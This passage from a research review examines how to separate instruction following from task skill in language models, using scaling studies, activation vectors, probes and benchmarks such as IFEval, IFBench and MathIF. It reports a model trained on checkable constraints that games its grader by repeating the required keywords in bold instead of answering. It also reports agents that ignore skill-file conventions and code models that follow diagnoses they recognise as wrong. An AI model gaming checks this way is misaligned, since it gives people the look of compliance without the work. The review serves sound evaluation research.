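Studying many more models also gets around the small number of points on each graph. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024) uses the scores of 1,186 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same six tests on every model. Base models and instruction-tuned models differed significantly on all six. Instruction-tuned models did not differ significantly from models given other kinds of further training.

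A larger 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang, summarized by Berti and colleagues, adds 4,569 models and six harder tests, including the instruction-following test IFEval. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of the twelve tests. Scores changed continuously with model size, though not always upwards. Gains became unreliable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones, above which scores on IFEval and two other tests declined.

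Sun and Wang's method is poorly suited to finding jumps, despite the impressive number of models. Wei and colleagues reported that scores on all or part of MMLU took off at 70 billion parameters for DeepMind's Chinchilla, 175 billion for GPT-3 and 280 billion for Gopher, another DeepMind model. If three families jump from 25% to 65% at those sizes, their average rises from 25% to 38%, then 52%, then 65%. With dozens of families, the average would appear to rise gradually. Sun and Wang's statistical model also fits a smooth curve to the data, so it would tend to turn a sudden rise into a steep but continuous one.

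The models aren't independent, either. In the 2024 data, more than half used the Llama architecture, and 63% were fine-tuned models, many of which presumably shared a base model. The median size was 6.6 billion parameters, and only about 2% of the models had between 35 and 80 billion. Five of the six original tests also included solved examples in the prompt, which would hide some failures to understand the task.

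The decline on IFEval is surprising, since it suggests that the largest models were worse at following instructions. Murthy and colleagues, and Farajidizaji and Raina, generally found the opposite within single model families. The largest models on a public leaderboard are few, and they differ from the smaller ones in age and in how their developers tuned them, so a handful with little or poor instruction tuning could produce the decline. Showing that size was responsible would require comparing models of different sizes that had received the same tuning.

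*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more careful way to combine leaderboard results. It explains scores on many tests through a few underlying abilities, which can grow differently in different model families. Because the method assumes that these abilities grow predictably with scale, it is more useful for estimating trends than for testing whether an ability appears suddenly.

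### What to measure besides the score

A curve of test scores across model sizes can't show by itself whether a jump comes from a rise in c (taking the prompt as intended) or in s (skill at the task), because either can raise the score in the earlier formula. A smoother measure, a larger test or repeated training runs can show whether the jump is real, but they don't separate c from s.

If scores in history, law and chemistry all rise sharply at the same model size, a shared cause is more likely than three separate improvements. That cause could be the answer format, but it could also be better reading comprehension or general knowledge.

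A few additional measurements on the models just before and after the jump would give much better evidence:

| Measurement | If instruction following caused the jump | If a new skill caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers in a valid format | Often jumps with the score | Already high before the jump |
| Accuracy among valid answers | Changes little | Jumps with the score |
| Score with solved examples | Smaller models catch up | Smaller models stay behind |
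| Score after training on the format, using other subjects | Smaller models catch up | Smaller models stay behind |

The first two take the least work, because a researcher can usually calculate them from stored answers. They miss cases where the model gives a valid answer to the wrong question, as many of the models in Farajidizaji and Raina's study did when told to choose a wrong option. A weak model's valid answers may also come mostly from easy questions.

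Adding solved examples to a prompt is informative mainly when it raises a model's score. If the examples don't help a small model, the model may lack the skill or may just be bad at learning from examples. The in-context-learning account of emergence is based on the second possibility. Many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected occurred with solved examples already in the prompt, so a misunderstanding that a few examples would clear up can't explain those jumps.

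Fine-tuned scores are more informative if the training data teaches the format without teaching the subject. On MMLU, results from such training and Zhao and colleagues' data on valid and invalid answers both suggest that much of the first rise above zero or above chance comes from learning to answer multiple-choice questions.

For GSM8K, the cause is still unclear, because Snell and colleagues and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues all trained their models on mathematics. A cleaner experiment would train small models on step-by-step answers to questions about cooking or geography, laid out like GSM8K solutions, and then test them on the mathematics problems. If the take-off moved as far as it does after mathematics training, the small models could already do most of the mathematics. If it hardly moved, models trained on mathematics had probably learned some of it from the worked solutions.

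## What models' internal activity shows about instructions

A test score reflects both instruction following and task skill, but the two might be easier to tell apart inside a model. If one part of a model's activity represents what the user wants and other parts carry out the task, copying the first part into a run with no instruction should make the model perform the task.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers (a vector) for every token and passes it on. Components called attention heads move information between tokens, and even a small model has hundreds of them.

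### A task in a single vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, developed the method that most later work uses. They worked with base models and solved examples. For the task of giving a word's opposite, the steps are:

1. Give the model many prompts with solved examples, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer reveal the task. Replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
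3. Repeat this for every head, and keep the heads with the largest average effect across tasks. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers kept 10 of 448.
4. Add together the average outputs of those heads for one task. The sum is the function vector.
5. Give the model a new word with no examples, add the vector about a third of the way through the layers, and see what the model writes.

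Across six tasks, such as finding opposites, naming capitals and translating words into French, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only words that the model got right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing skill the vector restores.

The vector could even override the text. When a prompt followed a word with "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave that word's opposite 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% with it.

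The vector is an average over many words, so it can't contain the answer for a new one. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it specifies the task and later layers carry it out. In the earlier formula, adding the vector raises c without changing s. Todd and colleagues also found that the vectors often encode what sort of words the answer should come from, but this information alone didn't reproduce the vectors' effect. A vector therefore holds more than the list of labels that Kung and Peng left in their stripped definitions.

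### Examples and instructions use mostly different heads

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) applied the method to written instructions, such as a request to map a country to its capital. They replaced the shuffled examples with text unrelated to the task, and tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on 50 datasets. In the best models, adding a vector built from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

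They then compared the 20 most important heads for instructions with the 20 most important for examples. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from intervening more strongly.

The small overlap between the heads for examples and the heads for instructions is weaker evidence of two mechanisms than it looks. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes another way of choosing heads for function vectors built from examples. On one task, the new method picked only two of the ten heads that the original method picked, and the vector from its heads scored 0.40, compared with 0.27 for the original. If two methods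 can pick mostly different heads for the same task and kind of prompt, different heads for examples and instructions need not mean that the model handles them differently.

Vectors built from instructions worked much better in tuned models than in base models, while vectors built from examples worked in both. In the OLMo-2 family, instruction vectors became more effective after instruction tuning and again after direct preference optimization, but the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference.

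Davidson and colleagues also took instruction vectors from tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. Three of the base models then did nearly as well as their tuned versions did with the same kind of vector. Those base models could evidently already perform the tasks but lacked a reliable way to get from the words of an instruction to the right internal state. This is close to a direct demonstration that the vectors made an existing skill usable. In the Llama-3.2 models, however, the borrowed vectors had little effect or slightly hurt performance.

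The researchers left out several classification datasets because a short instruction doesn't make the expected answer format clear enough. That is reasonable for their purpose, but format accounts for many of the misleading gains in test scores, and their results provide little evidence about its effect.

### *Patches of Nonlinearity*

Function vectors come from the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the question as well as the instruction. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for a representation of the instruction that forms earlier. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, each in three versions: the base model, the model after instruction tuning, and the model after direct preference optimization.

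The model had eight tasks. Four formed two pairs, and the tasks in each pair had the same inputs but different instructions. In one pair, the model had to state either the comparative or the opposite of an adjective, and in the other, either an animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. The remaining four tasks came from BIG-Bench and involved metaphors, implied answers, counting objects and sarcasm.

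The researchers recorded the vector at the last token of the instruction, which was always a full stop or a colon. They then ran the model on the question alone, preceded by a meaningless token, and replaced that token's vector with the recorded one at one or more layers. These models process text from left to right, so the activity at the full stop can't depend on the words after it. When "cold" follows the instruction "Given an adjective, state its antonym.", the vector at the full stop can contain information about antonyms but not about the specific answer, "hot".

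The main measure of the effect is reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer is the model's most probable next token, 1/2 if it is second and 1/10 if it is tenth. The table shows the largest average rise in reciprocal rank from replacing the vector at one or two layers.

| Task | 1B, base | 1B, fully tuned | 7B, base | 7B, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of an adjective | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
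| Comparative of an adjective | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Colour of an animal | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whether an animal can fly | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The best results clustered at a few layers, which the researchers take as evidence that the model forms a compact representation of the instruction before it reads the question. But the effects are small. On the BIG-Bench tasks, the rise in the tuned 1-billion-parameter models was never more than 0.01, whereas it would have been close to 1 if the right answer had moved from far down the list to first place every time. The vector at the full stop evidently contains some information about the task, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute for the instruction.

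In the table, base models do about as well as tuned ones, or better. This fits the finding by Hewitt and colleagues that base models already rank the right response to an instruction above a random one. It fits less well with the paper's claim that instruction tuning is indispensable for making these vectors usable by the model. The tuned 7-billion-parameter models did show larger rises in the raw score of the right answer, but the researchers warn that this measure can mislead, because a large vector may raise the scores of all tokens.

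#### What is nonlinear

The title contrasts how the vectors are arranged with what they do. The researchers had ChatGPT write 200 rewordings of each instruction in the paired tasks, then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to identify the task from the vector. The probe was right more than 98% of the time in both base and tuned models, so a flat boundary can separate the vectors for different tasks.

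Their effects, according to the paper, don't simply add up. Replacing the vector at two layers did more than the two separate effects combined:

effect(layers i and j) ≥ effect(layer i) + effect(layer j)

This would affect the whole method, because an experiment that tests one component at a time could miss a component that works only in combination with others.

The paper's averages support the inequality in some cases and contradict it in others. When the small base model had to say whether an animal can fly, layers 4 and 8 raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17 together but by at most about 0.05 each alone. For the colour of an animal, layers 6 and 7 raised it by 0.14 together and by 0.11 and 0.10 alone. Reciprocal rank exaggerates combined effects, because moving an answer from 100th place to 50th adds only 0.01, while moving it from second to first adds 0.5.

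Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the inequality held significantly for every model and task, but their test appears to contain an error. They scored each of 100 samples 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it didn't, then ran a t-test. Every t value in their tables is −985 or lower. An even split gives −985.0 if the test compares the mean score with 50 instead of 0.5, and no other split gives a value noticeably closer to zero. With that comparison, the result is significant whatever the data. The t value for layers 3 and 4 of the small base model on object counting would then mean that the inequality held in one sample out of 100.

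#### Different instructions, different paths

The researchers also traced how information flows from each token to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. Paths that favoured the right answer started most often at the end of the instruction. The flying task was an exception, as most of these paths started at the end of the instruction's first sentence. This still fits the theory, because the second sentence asks for "yes" or "no".

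For the two adjective tasks, the active heads in the instruction-tuned model overlapped by 95% in the first three layers and by 33% in layers 6 to 9. The paper concludes that the early layers build the representation in much the same way for every instruction, and that this representation then determines which later components carry out the task. The figures depend on how the researchers traced connections, though. In the base model, the overlap in layers 6 to 9 was 50% when they followed only the strongest connection at each step and 93% when they followed two.

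#### An answer of the right type

Before these experiments, Bigoulaeva and colleagues scored each model's ordinary answers on exact match accuracy, which counts correct answers, and instructional accuracy, which counts answers of the right type, whether or not they are correct. If a model says that a flamingo is blue, the answer counts only toward instructional accuracy. Instructional accuracy was above 50% for most models and tasks.

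This comes close to measuring c separately from s, although the criteria are loose. When the task was to give an adjective's opposite, another language model checked only that the answer was an English adjective in its ordinary form, so a model could pass by repeating the adjective it was given.

They used the two measures only to check that the tasks were suitable. When they transplanted the vectors, they looked only at the correct answer. The experiment would have shown much more about instruction following if they had also checked whether a transplanted colour instruction made the model name more colours, right or wrong.

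### Predicting whether a model will comply

A model can represent an instruction and still not follow it, as in the behavioural tests where models told to give a wrong answer gave the right one. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on a model's activity at the start of its response to predict whether it would comply. They used simple instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword.

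The results are given as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but only between 0.50 and 0.56 on new types of instruction. A probe trained on keyword instructions for letters and essays might therefore work for poems, but would be almost useless for an instruction about how the response should end.

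Part of a probe's good score may also come from surface features visible in the prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines what models do when instructions conflict. Its best probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.97, which was 17 points higher than surface features alone. The paper rightly compares the probe with those features rather than with chance. Asking the model can also work better than probing it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), a model's own account of which ingredients it would avoid in a dish was 87.8% accurate, which was better than any probe of its activity. Predictions based only on how often it avoided each ingredient were 77.4% accurate.

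It is also unclear what a successful probe detects. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses similar probes at the end of the instruction to predict whether the model will succeed at the task, so a probe for compliance might partly detect difficulty. Heo and colleagues tested this and found that the direction their probe used was tied more closely to how the prompt was phrased than to how hard the task or instruction was. Familiar phrasing doesn't seem to explain this, since *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that how predictable a prompt's text is to a model is almost unrelated to whether the model will follow it.

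Heo and colleagues also pushed the models' activity along the direction they had found, which raised compliance more than pushing it along random directions did. This comparison is necessary because even random pushes increased compliance in *Who is In Charge?*, a study of conflicts between system and user instructions. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), a later study, found that using internal activity improved estimates of whether a model had complied, but the estimates were still inadequate in more complex cases.

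### One competence or many

Moving a vector shows that the vector can be enough to make a model perform a task, but not that the model normally works that way. To test whether the model depends on the vector, researchers would have to remove it from an ordinary run and check whether the model stops following the instruction while keeping its other abilities.

Nearly all the tasks in these experiments can also be stated in one sentence and answered in one word. A request for a 500-word letter that mentions a refund, avoids legal terms and ends with a question may not have a single compact representation. The model has to keep following such an instruction for hundreds of tokens, and finding a vector for "antonym" does little to explain how.

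Even the representation of a simple instruction can depend on its wording. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained probes on one wording to detect which instruction a model had received, then tested them on another. The probes worked across wordings at layers 24 and 32 but not in earlier layers. At layer 12, they did worse than guessing when trained on other wordings and tested on one without an obvious cue word, or when trained on that one and tested on the others. This is a reason to be cautious about any probe trained on many rewordings of the same instruction, like the one in *Patches of Nonlinearity*.

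A model could have one internal state for "give the opposite" and another for "translate into French" without having a general mechanism for following instructions. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for such a mechanism with probes on nine tasks in three tuned models. Probes trained across tasks did worse than probes trained for a single task, and they concluded that models coordinate a range of skills instead of using one universal process. The failure of Heo and colleagues' probes on new types of instruction also suggests that there is no general mechanism.

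If that is right, the c in the earlier formula has a different value for each kind of instruction, and tuning can raise some values without raising others. FLAN's gains on held-out tasks show that training on some instructions helps with others. But this could happen without a single mechanism, since tasks can share only some of their components.

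## Benchmarks and observations of current systems

Developers usually report how well a model follows instructions separately from its scores for mathematics, coding and knowledge. The most popular test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It uses only instructions that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, so it needs no human or AI judge. It has 25 types of instruction and 541 prompts. The researchers wrote each prompt by adding one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic request. They used a language model to find prompts that made no sense and to reword the rest, then checked the results by hand.

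One IFEval prompt is a request for the name of the person who built the first artificial ice rink, along with the location and year, and it includes the instruction "Use less than 487 words". The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in about ten words. The scoring program awards the point based on the word count alone, so it would do the same if the response gave the wrong builder or left out the location. IFEval therefore measures instruction following almost separately from task skill, but only for instructions that have a written check.

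Strict scoring checks the response as written. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the response fails because the asterisks that mark bold text change the ending. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the response, made by keeping or removing the font marks, the first line and the last line, and passes the response if any version passes. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also hide a real mistake. For example, if the limit is 100 words and the model writes 105, with seven in the first line, removing that line leaves 98 words and the response passes.

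The score also depends on whether it counts instructions or prompts. If a model follows the only instruction in one prompt and two of the three in another, it has followed 75% of the instructions but fully satisfied only 50% of the prompts. Under strict scoring in 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions and fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts. Loose scoring added about two points to each figure.

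### Constraints that models haven't practised

IFEval no longer distinguishes well between good models. According to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, many leading models score above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. IFBench, the paper's test set, keeps IFEval's method but has 58 new constraints, added to 300 requests from real users. A model might have to write two statements for every question, or put every third word in French. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

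"Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following", the paper that introduced IFBench, concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of instruction. The gap between models' scores on the two benchmarks is weak evidence for this, because the researchers deliberately included challenging constraints in IFBench. A model that had never practised IFEval would also find it hard to put every third word in French.

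One of their training experiments is better evidence. They trained models on IFEval's types of constraint but with different numbers, for instance limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's range or on a wider range that included it. All the models took the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. The models had partly learned to handle particular numbers.

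Reinforcement learning on checkable constraints improved the instruction following of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model but left its mathematics and knowledge about the same. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, while its scores on GSM8K (mathematics) and MMLU (knowledge) fell by one or two points.

However, the training reward did not measure response quality, and the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example of over-training, the prompt contained a problem about a flower shop's most profitable price. It also asked for at least 972 words, "interview" at least five times, four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The response only repeated the five required words in bold. A program that checks only the constraints could give it full marks.

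Adding a reward for general quality brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30. That run lasted only 1,100 steps, so less training may explain some of the drop.

#### Better data or more data

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two collections of instructions, using either the whole collection or a tenth of it chosen by one of five methods meant to find the most useful examples. Models tuned on a selected tenth usually did better on tests of knowledge and on answer quality. With one collection, the paper's own method raised Llama's GSM8K score from 47.5 to 55.2 and its MMLU score from 61.8 to 63.5, but lowered its IFEval score from 48.8 to 42.4. For both models and both collections, tuning on the whole collection gave the best IFEval score.

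The IFEval results suggest that instruction following depends more on the amount of data than on its quality. The experiment can't separate the two, because the IFEval comparison didn't include a model trained on a random tenth of the data. If such a model had scored 35, careful selection would have helped instruction following, but not enough to make up for discarding 90% of the examples.

Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the answers from the models tuned on selected data. LIMA's success with 1,000 examples was also measured by judges' preferences. A small set of good examples may be enough to make a model's answers pleasant and relevant, while getting it to keep exactly to a word limit takes more training.

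### Many instructions at once

A single constraint is now easy for the best models, so some researchers add more. IFScale, by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), tests whether a model can include between 10 and 500 required keywords in a response. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that, of 20 models tested, the strongest stayed fairly stable up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply. But as *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out, the strongest models still don't collapse at 500 keywords, so a score at 500 can't show how much they can handle.

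When a response must follow every instruction to pass, scores fall as instructions are added, partly because each one is another chance to fail. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rates for single instructions, which range from 62% for an exact character count to 100% for including a title. Ten of these instructions are to include keywords (98%), repeat a keyword (96%), avoid certain words (95%), write a set number of sentences (73%), paragraphs (87%) or bullet points (88%), add placeholders (95%), include a title (100%), use quotation marks (100%) and use no commas (100%). If combining them didn't change the success rate for each, and failures were independent, GPT-4o would follow all ten in only about 47% of responses.

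Instructions can also conflict. A response can't easily discuss eight examples in under 50 words. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) measured the tension among up to ten instructions and found it an important reason for the decline in scores. To that extent, a lower score is due more to the prompt than to the model.

*LIFT* (October 2026) tests whether a model follows the instructions for one section of a document less well when other sections have more instructions. For each step up in the number of instructions elsewhere, the score for a section fell by 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano and by 1.5% for GPT-5.5. It barely changed for Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The strongest models also had different weaknesses. On instructions about code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 98%, while the other three frontier models scored between 73% and 83%.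 These differences fit the evidence from models' internals that instruction following is a collection of skills.

Real instructions to AI agents are longer than most benchmark prompts. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting such tasks into parts with shorter instructions.

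### Solving the problem and missing the constraint

We can learn more about the difference between skill and instruction following from a benchmark that measures both on the same response. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) did this in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*. They gave 36 models four words, such as dog, catch, throw and frisbee, and asked for a sentence that used them all "in the specified order". "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" is correct. A sentence that puts "throw" before "catch" uses the right words but breaks the instruction.

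Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, were almost equally good at the basic task, covering 95.7% and 97.3% of the words. But Llama 3.1 produced the words in the right order only 41.2% of the time, compared with 66.8% for Llama 3.3. Without the phrase about order in the prompt, these figures were about 16% and 19%, so both models had understood the request to some extent. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, got the order right 74.4% of the time when asked to. Some orders make it hard to write a sensible sentence, so the failures probably also involve some lack of skill.

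Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested 23 reasoning models on mathematics. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 problems, from primary school exercises to competition questions, each with one to three checkable constraints. A model might have to answer in Chinese, avoid commas or use fewer than 500 words. They scored the solutions and the constraints separately, and also gave the models the same problems without constraints. These are some of the results, in percent:

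| Model | Obeyed every constraint | Right answer with constraints | Right answer without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 64.3 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 58.6 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 54.1 | 71.2 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 67.6 | 65.5 |

Qwen3-14B had the highest compliance score, at 50.7%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved more problems than Qwen3-14B when both had constraints to obey, but it obeyed them less than a third as often. It gave 284 right answers and obeyed every constraint in 65 responses. Even if all 65 were also correct, that leaves at least 219 problems, or 52% of the total, that it solved while breaking a constraint.

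Fu and colleagues argue that reasoning and instruction following are in tension, and that models which reason better often comply less. Their table doesn't show this pattern across the 23 models. The rank correlation between solving the math problems without constraints and following the constraints is about 0.84, so models that were better at math usually also followed instructions better. Their comparison of models built from the same base model is better evidence of a tension, since the reasoning version scored lower on IFEval than the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This suggests that some training for reasoning neglects or damages instruction following, not that a model has to give up one to gain the other.

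Adding constraints also lowered most models' mathematics scores. The constraints may have distracted the models, but some could have made a correct answer harder for the scoring program to recognize.

#### Instructions about the reasoning

A reasoning model can break an instruction in its reasoning and then follow it in its answer. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, scored the two separately. The final answers of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed 89.9% of IFEval's instructions, but its reasoning followed 38.2%.

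IFEval's instructions refer to the "response", which might reasonably be read as the final answer. *ReasonIF* (2025) instead used instructions specifically about the reasoning, such as which language to reason in. For every open model it tested, fewer than 25% of the reasoning traces complied, and compliance fell further on harder tasks.

Puerto and colleagues then trained small sets of extra weights on instructions about reasoning. The set that worked best raised the Qwen3 model's instruction-following score to 68.4% in its reasoning but lowered it to 54.4% in its answers. When they switched to a different set just before the answer, the reasoning score stayed at 68.4% and the answer score rose to 87.0%. Training a model to follow instructions in one part of its output evidently doesn't guarantee that it will follow them in another part, and can make it less likely to.

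### Agents that reach the goal in their own way

People increasingly give AI agents reusable instruction files called skills, which describe how to do a certain kind of job, including which tools to use and which conventions to follow. Skills in this sense have little to do with task skill. In June 2026, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills, published *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*. They generated about 1,000 tasks from about 500 skills and tested 19 models, each with and without access to the relevant skill.

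In one task, the agent must repair a script that uses an outdated command to manage files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The score for reaching the goal includes whether the new script exists and downloads the right model. The score for following instructions covers whether the agent used the new command throughout and identified itself as the skill requires. Each score is out of 100.

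| Model | Goal, without skill | Goal, with skill | Instructions, without skill | Instructions, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 85.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 90.3 | 97.2 | 51.2 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 56.5 | 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 40.1 | 59.0 |

With access to the skill, every model except two Nemotron models from Nvidia scored above 84 for reaching the goal. Scores for following instructions varied much more, and several capable models were 25 to 30 points behind the best.

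Without the skill, Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 scored almost the same on both measures. With it, Sonnet's instruction-following score rose by 37 points, while Kimi's rose by 11.

The scores without the skill show how often a model does what the instructions require by accident, which is g in the earlier formula. If a model that follows an instruction always earns the points (s = 1), we can solve the formula for c:

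c = (A − g) / (1 − g)

For Sonnet, that is (0.859 − 0.490) / 0.510, or about 72%. For Kimi, it is (0.601 − 0.487) / 0.513, or about 22%. The raw scores of 86 and 60 make the two models look much closer than they are. These estimates are rough, since an instruction may also be too hard for a model to carry out.

The narrow range of goal scores partly reflects easy tasks. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't produce goals hard enough to separate the strongest models, so Kimi might fall behind Sonnet on harder ones. A low instruction score could also mean that the agent never read the file properly, even though the researchers had told it the skill was available. Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge, so it graded its own work and that of other Claude models. The researchers found that its grades generally agreed with their spot checks. A bias towards Claude would not explain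 why GLM 5.1, from a different developer, did nearly as well.

### Code models that carry out a wrong diagnosis

The code models in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (July 2026) often followed the instruction but missed the goal, whereas the agents above often reached the goal without following the instructions. As described earlier, the five models did worst at repairing programs when given a wrong diagnosis, although they mostly labelled the diagnosis as wrong when asked separately.

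One faulty program calls a function named "to_back", but the name is misspelled as "to_backt" in the function's definition. The wrong diagnosis attributes the failure to an unrelated function that handles right turns and specifies exactly how to change it. In the example response, the model made that change and did not fix the misspelling. The program passed 5 of its 99 tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 90% of the 538 problems with the correct diagnosis and 60% with the wrong one. GPT-5.3 Codex fell only from 96% to 85%. For each model, many more problems went from solved to unsolved than the reverse (175 versus 13 for Sonnet). A statistical test shows that chance can't plausibly explain such a difference.

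This comparison exaggerates the harm, because a correct diagnosis contains much of the solution. Even a model that ignored every wrong diagnosis would solve fewer problems without that help. It is fairer to compare a wrong diagnosis with no diagnosis. The study reports that, compared with no diagnosis, a wrong one lowered scores for the three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Coder. The evidence that models were following bad advice, and not just lacking good advice, is therefore strongest for those three.

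The claim that the models knew the diagnosis was wrong also needs a control. The researchers gave the models only wrong diagnoses to classify, so a model that called every diagnosis incorrect would get a perfect score without recognizing any errors. Mixing in correct diagnoses would have been an easy way to check for this.

More reasoning did not help most of the models, but the test was hardly fair. The reasoning and the code shared a limit of 5,000 tokens, and many responses reached it before the model had written any code. The main runs used little or no reasoning. A model with room to assess the diagnosis before acting on it might do better.

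It's also debatable whether these count as failures to follow instructions. The user asked the model to change a particular function, and it did, so a checker like IFEval's would pass the response. But the user presumably wanted a working program, and a good human colleague would probably have mentioned the misspelling.

### Whether instruction following is a separate factor

If instruction following is a separate competence, factor analysis of many models' scores might reveal it. This method looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. If models that do well on one reading test also do well on the others, but not necessarily in mathematics, the analysis will tend to produce separate factors for reading and mathematics.

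Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tests and found three factors. They called these comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and none of them was instruction following. Together the three factors explained 82% of the variation in scores.

That result is weak evidence against instruction following being a separate competence, because none of the 27 tests was designed to measure it. If every test depends partly on following the prompt, the influence of instruction following will be spread across the other factors. Only eight of the 29 models had received instruction tuning, and five of those were versions of InstructGPT. The researchers also acknowledge that the fit was poor.

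Some evidence suggests that instruction following was mixed into the reasoning factor. The tests most closely tied to that factor include GSM8K, as expected, but also TruthfulQA and a test that asks whether a comment is toxic. Burnell and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA belongs there because a model has to reason in order to reject a tempting falsehood. Alternatively, instruction tuning may improve scores on all three tests. The reasoning factor correlated at 0.44 with instruction tuning, compared with 0.23 for comprehension and −0.50 for language modelling. With so few tuned models, most of them from one company, the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

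Larger sets of scores now include IFEval, such as the one Sun and Wang used to study the effect of model size. But one test is not enough to establish a factor, because the analysis can't separate a general ability to follow instructions from whatever is peculiar to IFEval. A better analysis would include IFEval, IFBench, MathIF's constraint scores and the agents' instruction scores, along with tests of mathematics and knowledge. It would test whether the four instruction-following scores correlate more strongly with each other than with the mathematics and knowledge scores.

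The correlation of 0.84 in the MathIF results suggests that a factor analysis might misleadingly merge instruction following with mathematical skill, because developers with the resources to improve one usually improve the other. Height and weight are also strongly correlated, but a person can gain weight without growing taller. Cases such as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, or the Tülu model before and after training, are better evidence that instruction following and mathematical skill can change separately.

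### What a program can't check

IFEval leaves out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because people disagree about what would satisfy them. IFBench has the same limit, and according to its paper, checkable constraints can also seem contrived. For example, few people need a summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet.

Both tests also exclude prompts whose instructions contradict each other, which makes the scores easier to interpret but leaves out a common problem. If a company tells its chatbot to answer only in English and a customer asks for French, the model has to decide whose instruction takes priority. A program can check which language the model used, but someone must decide which language was correct before the program can score the response.

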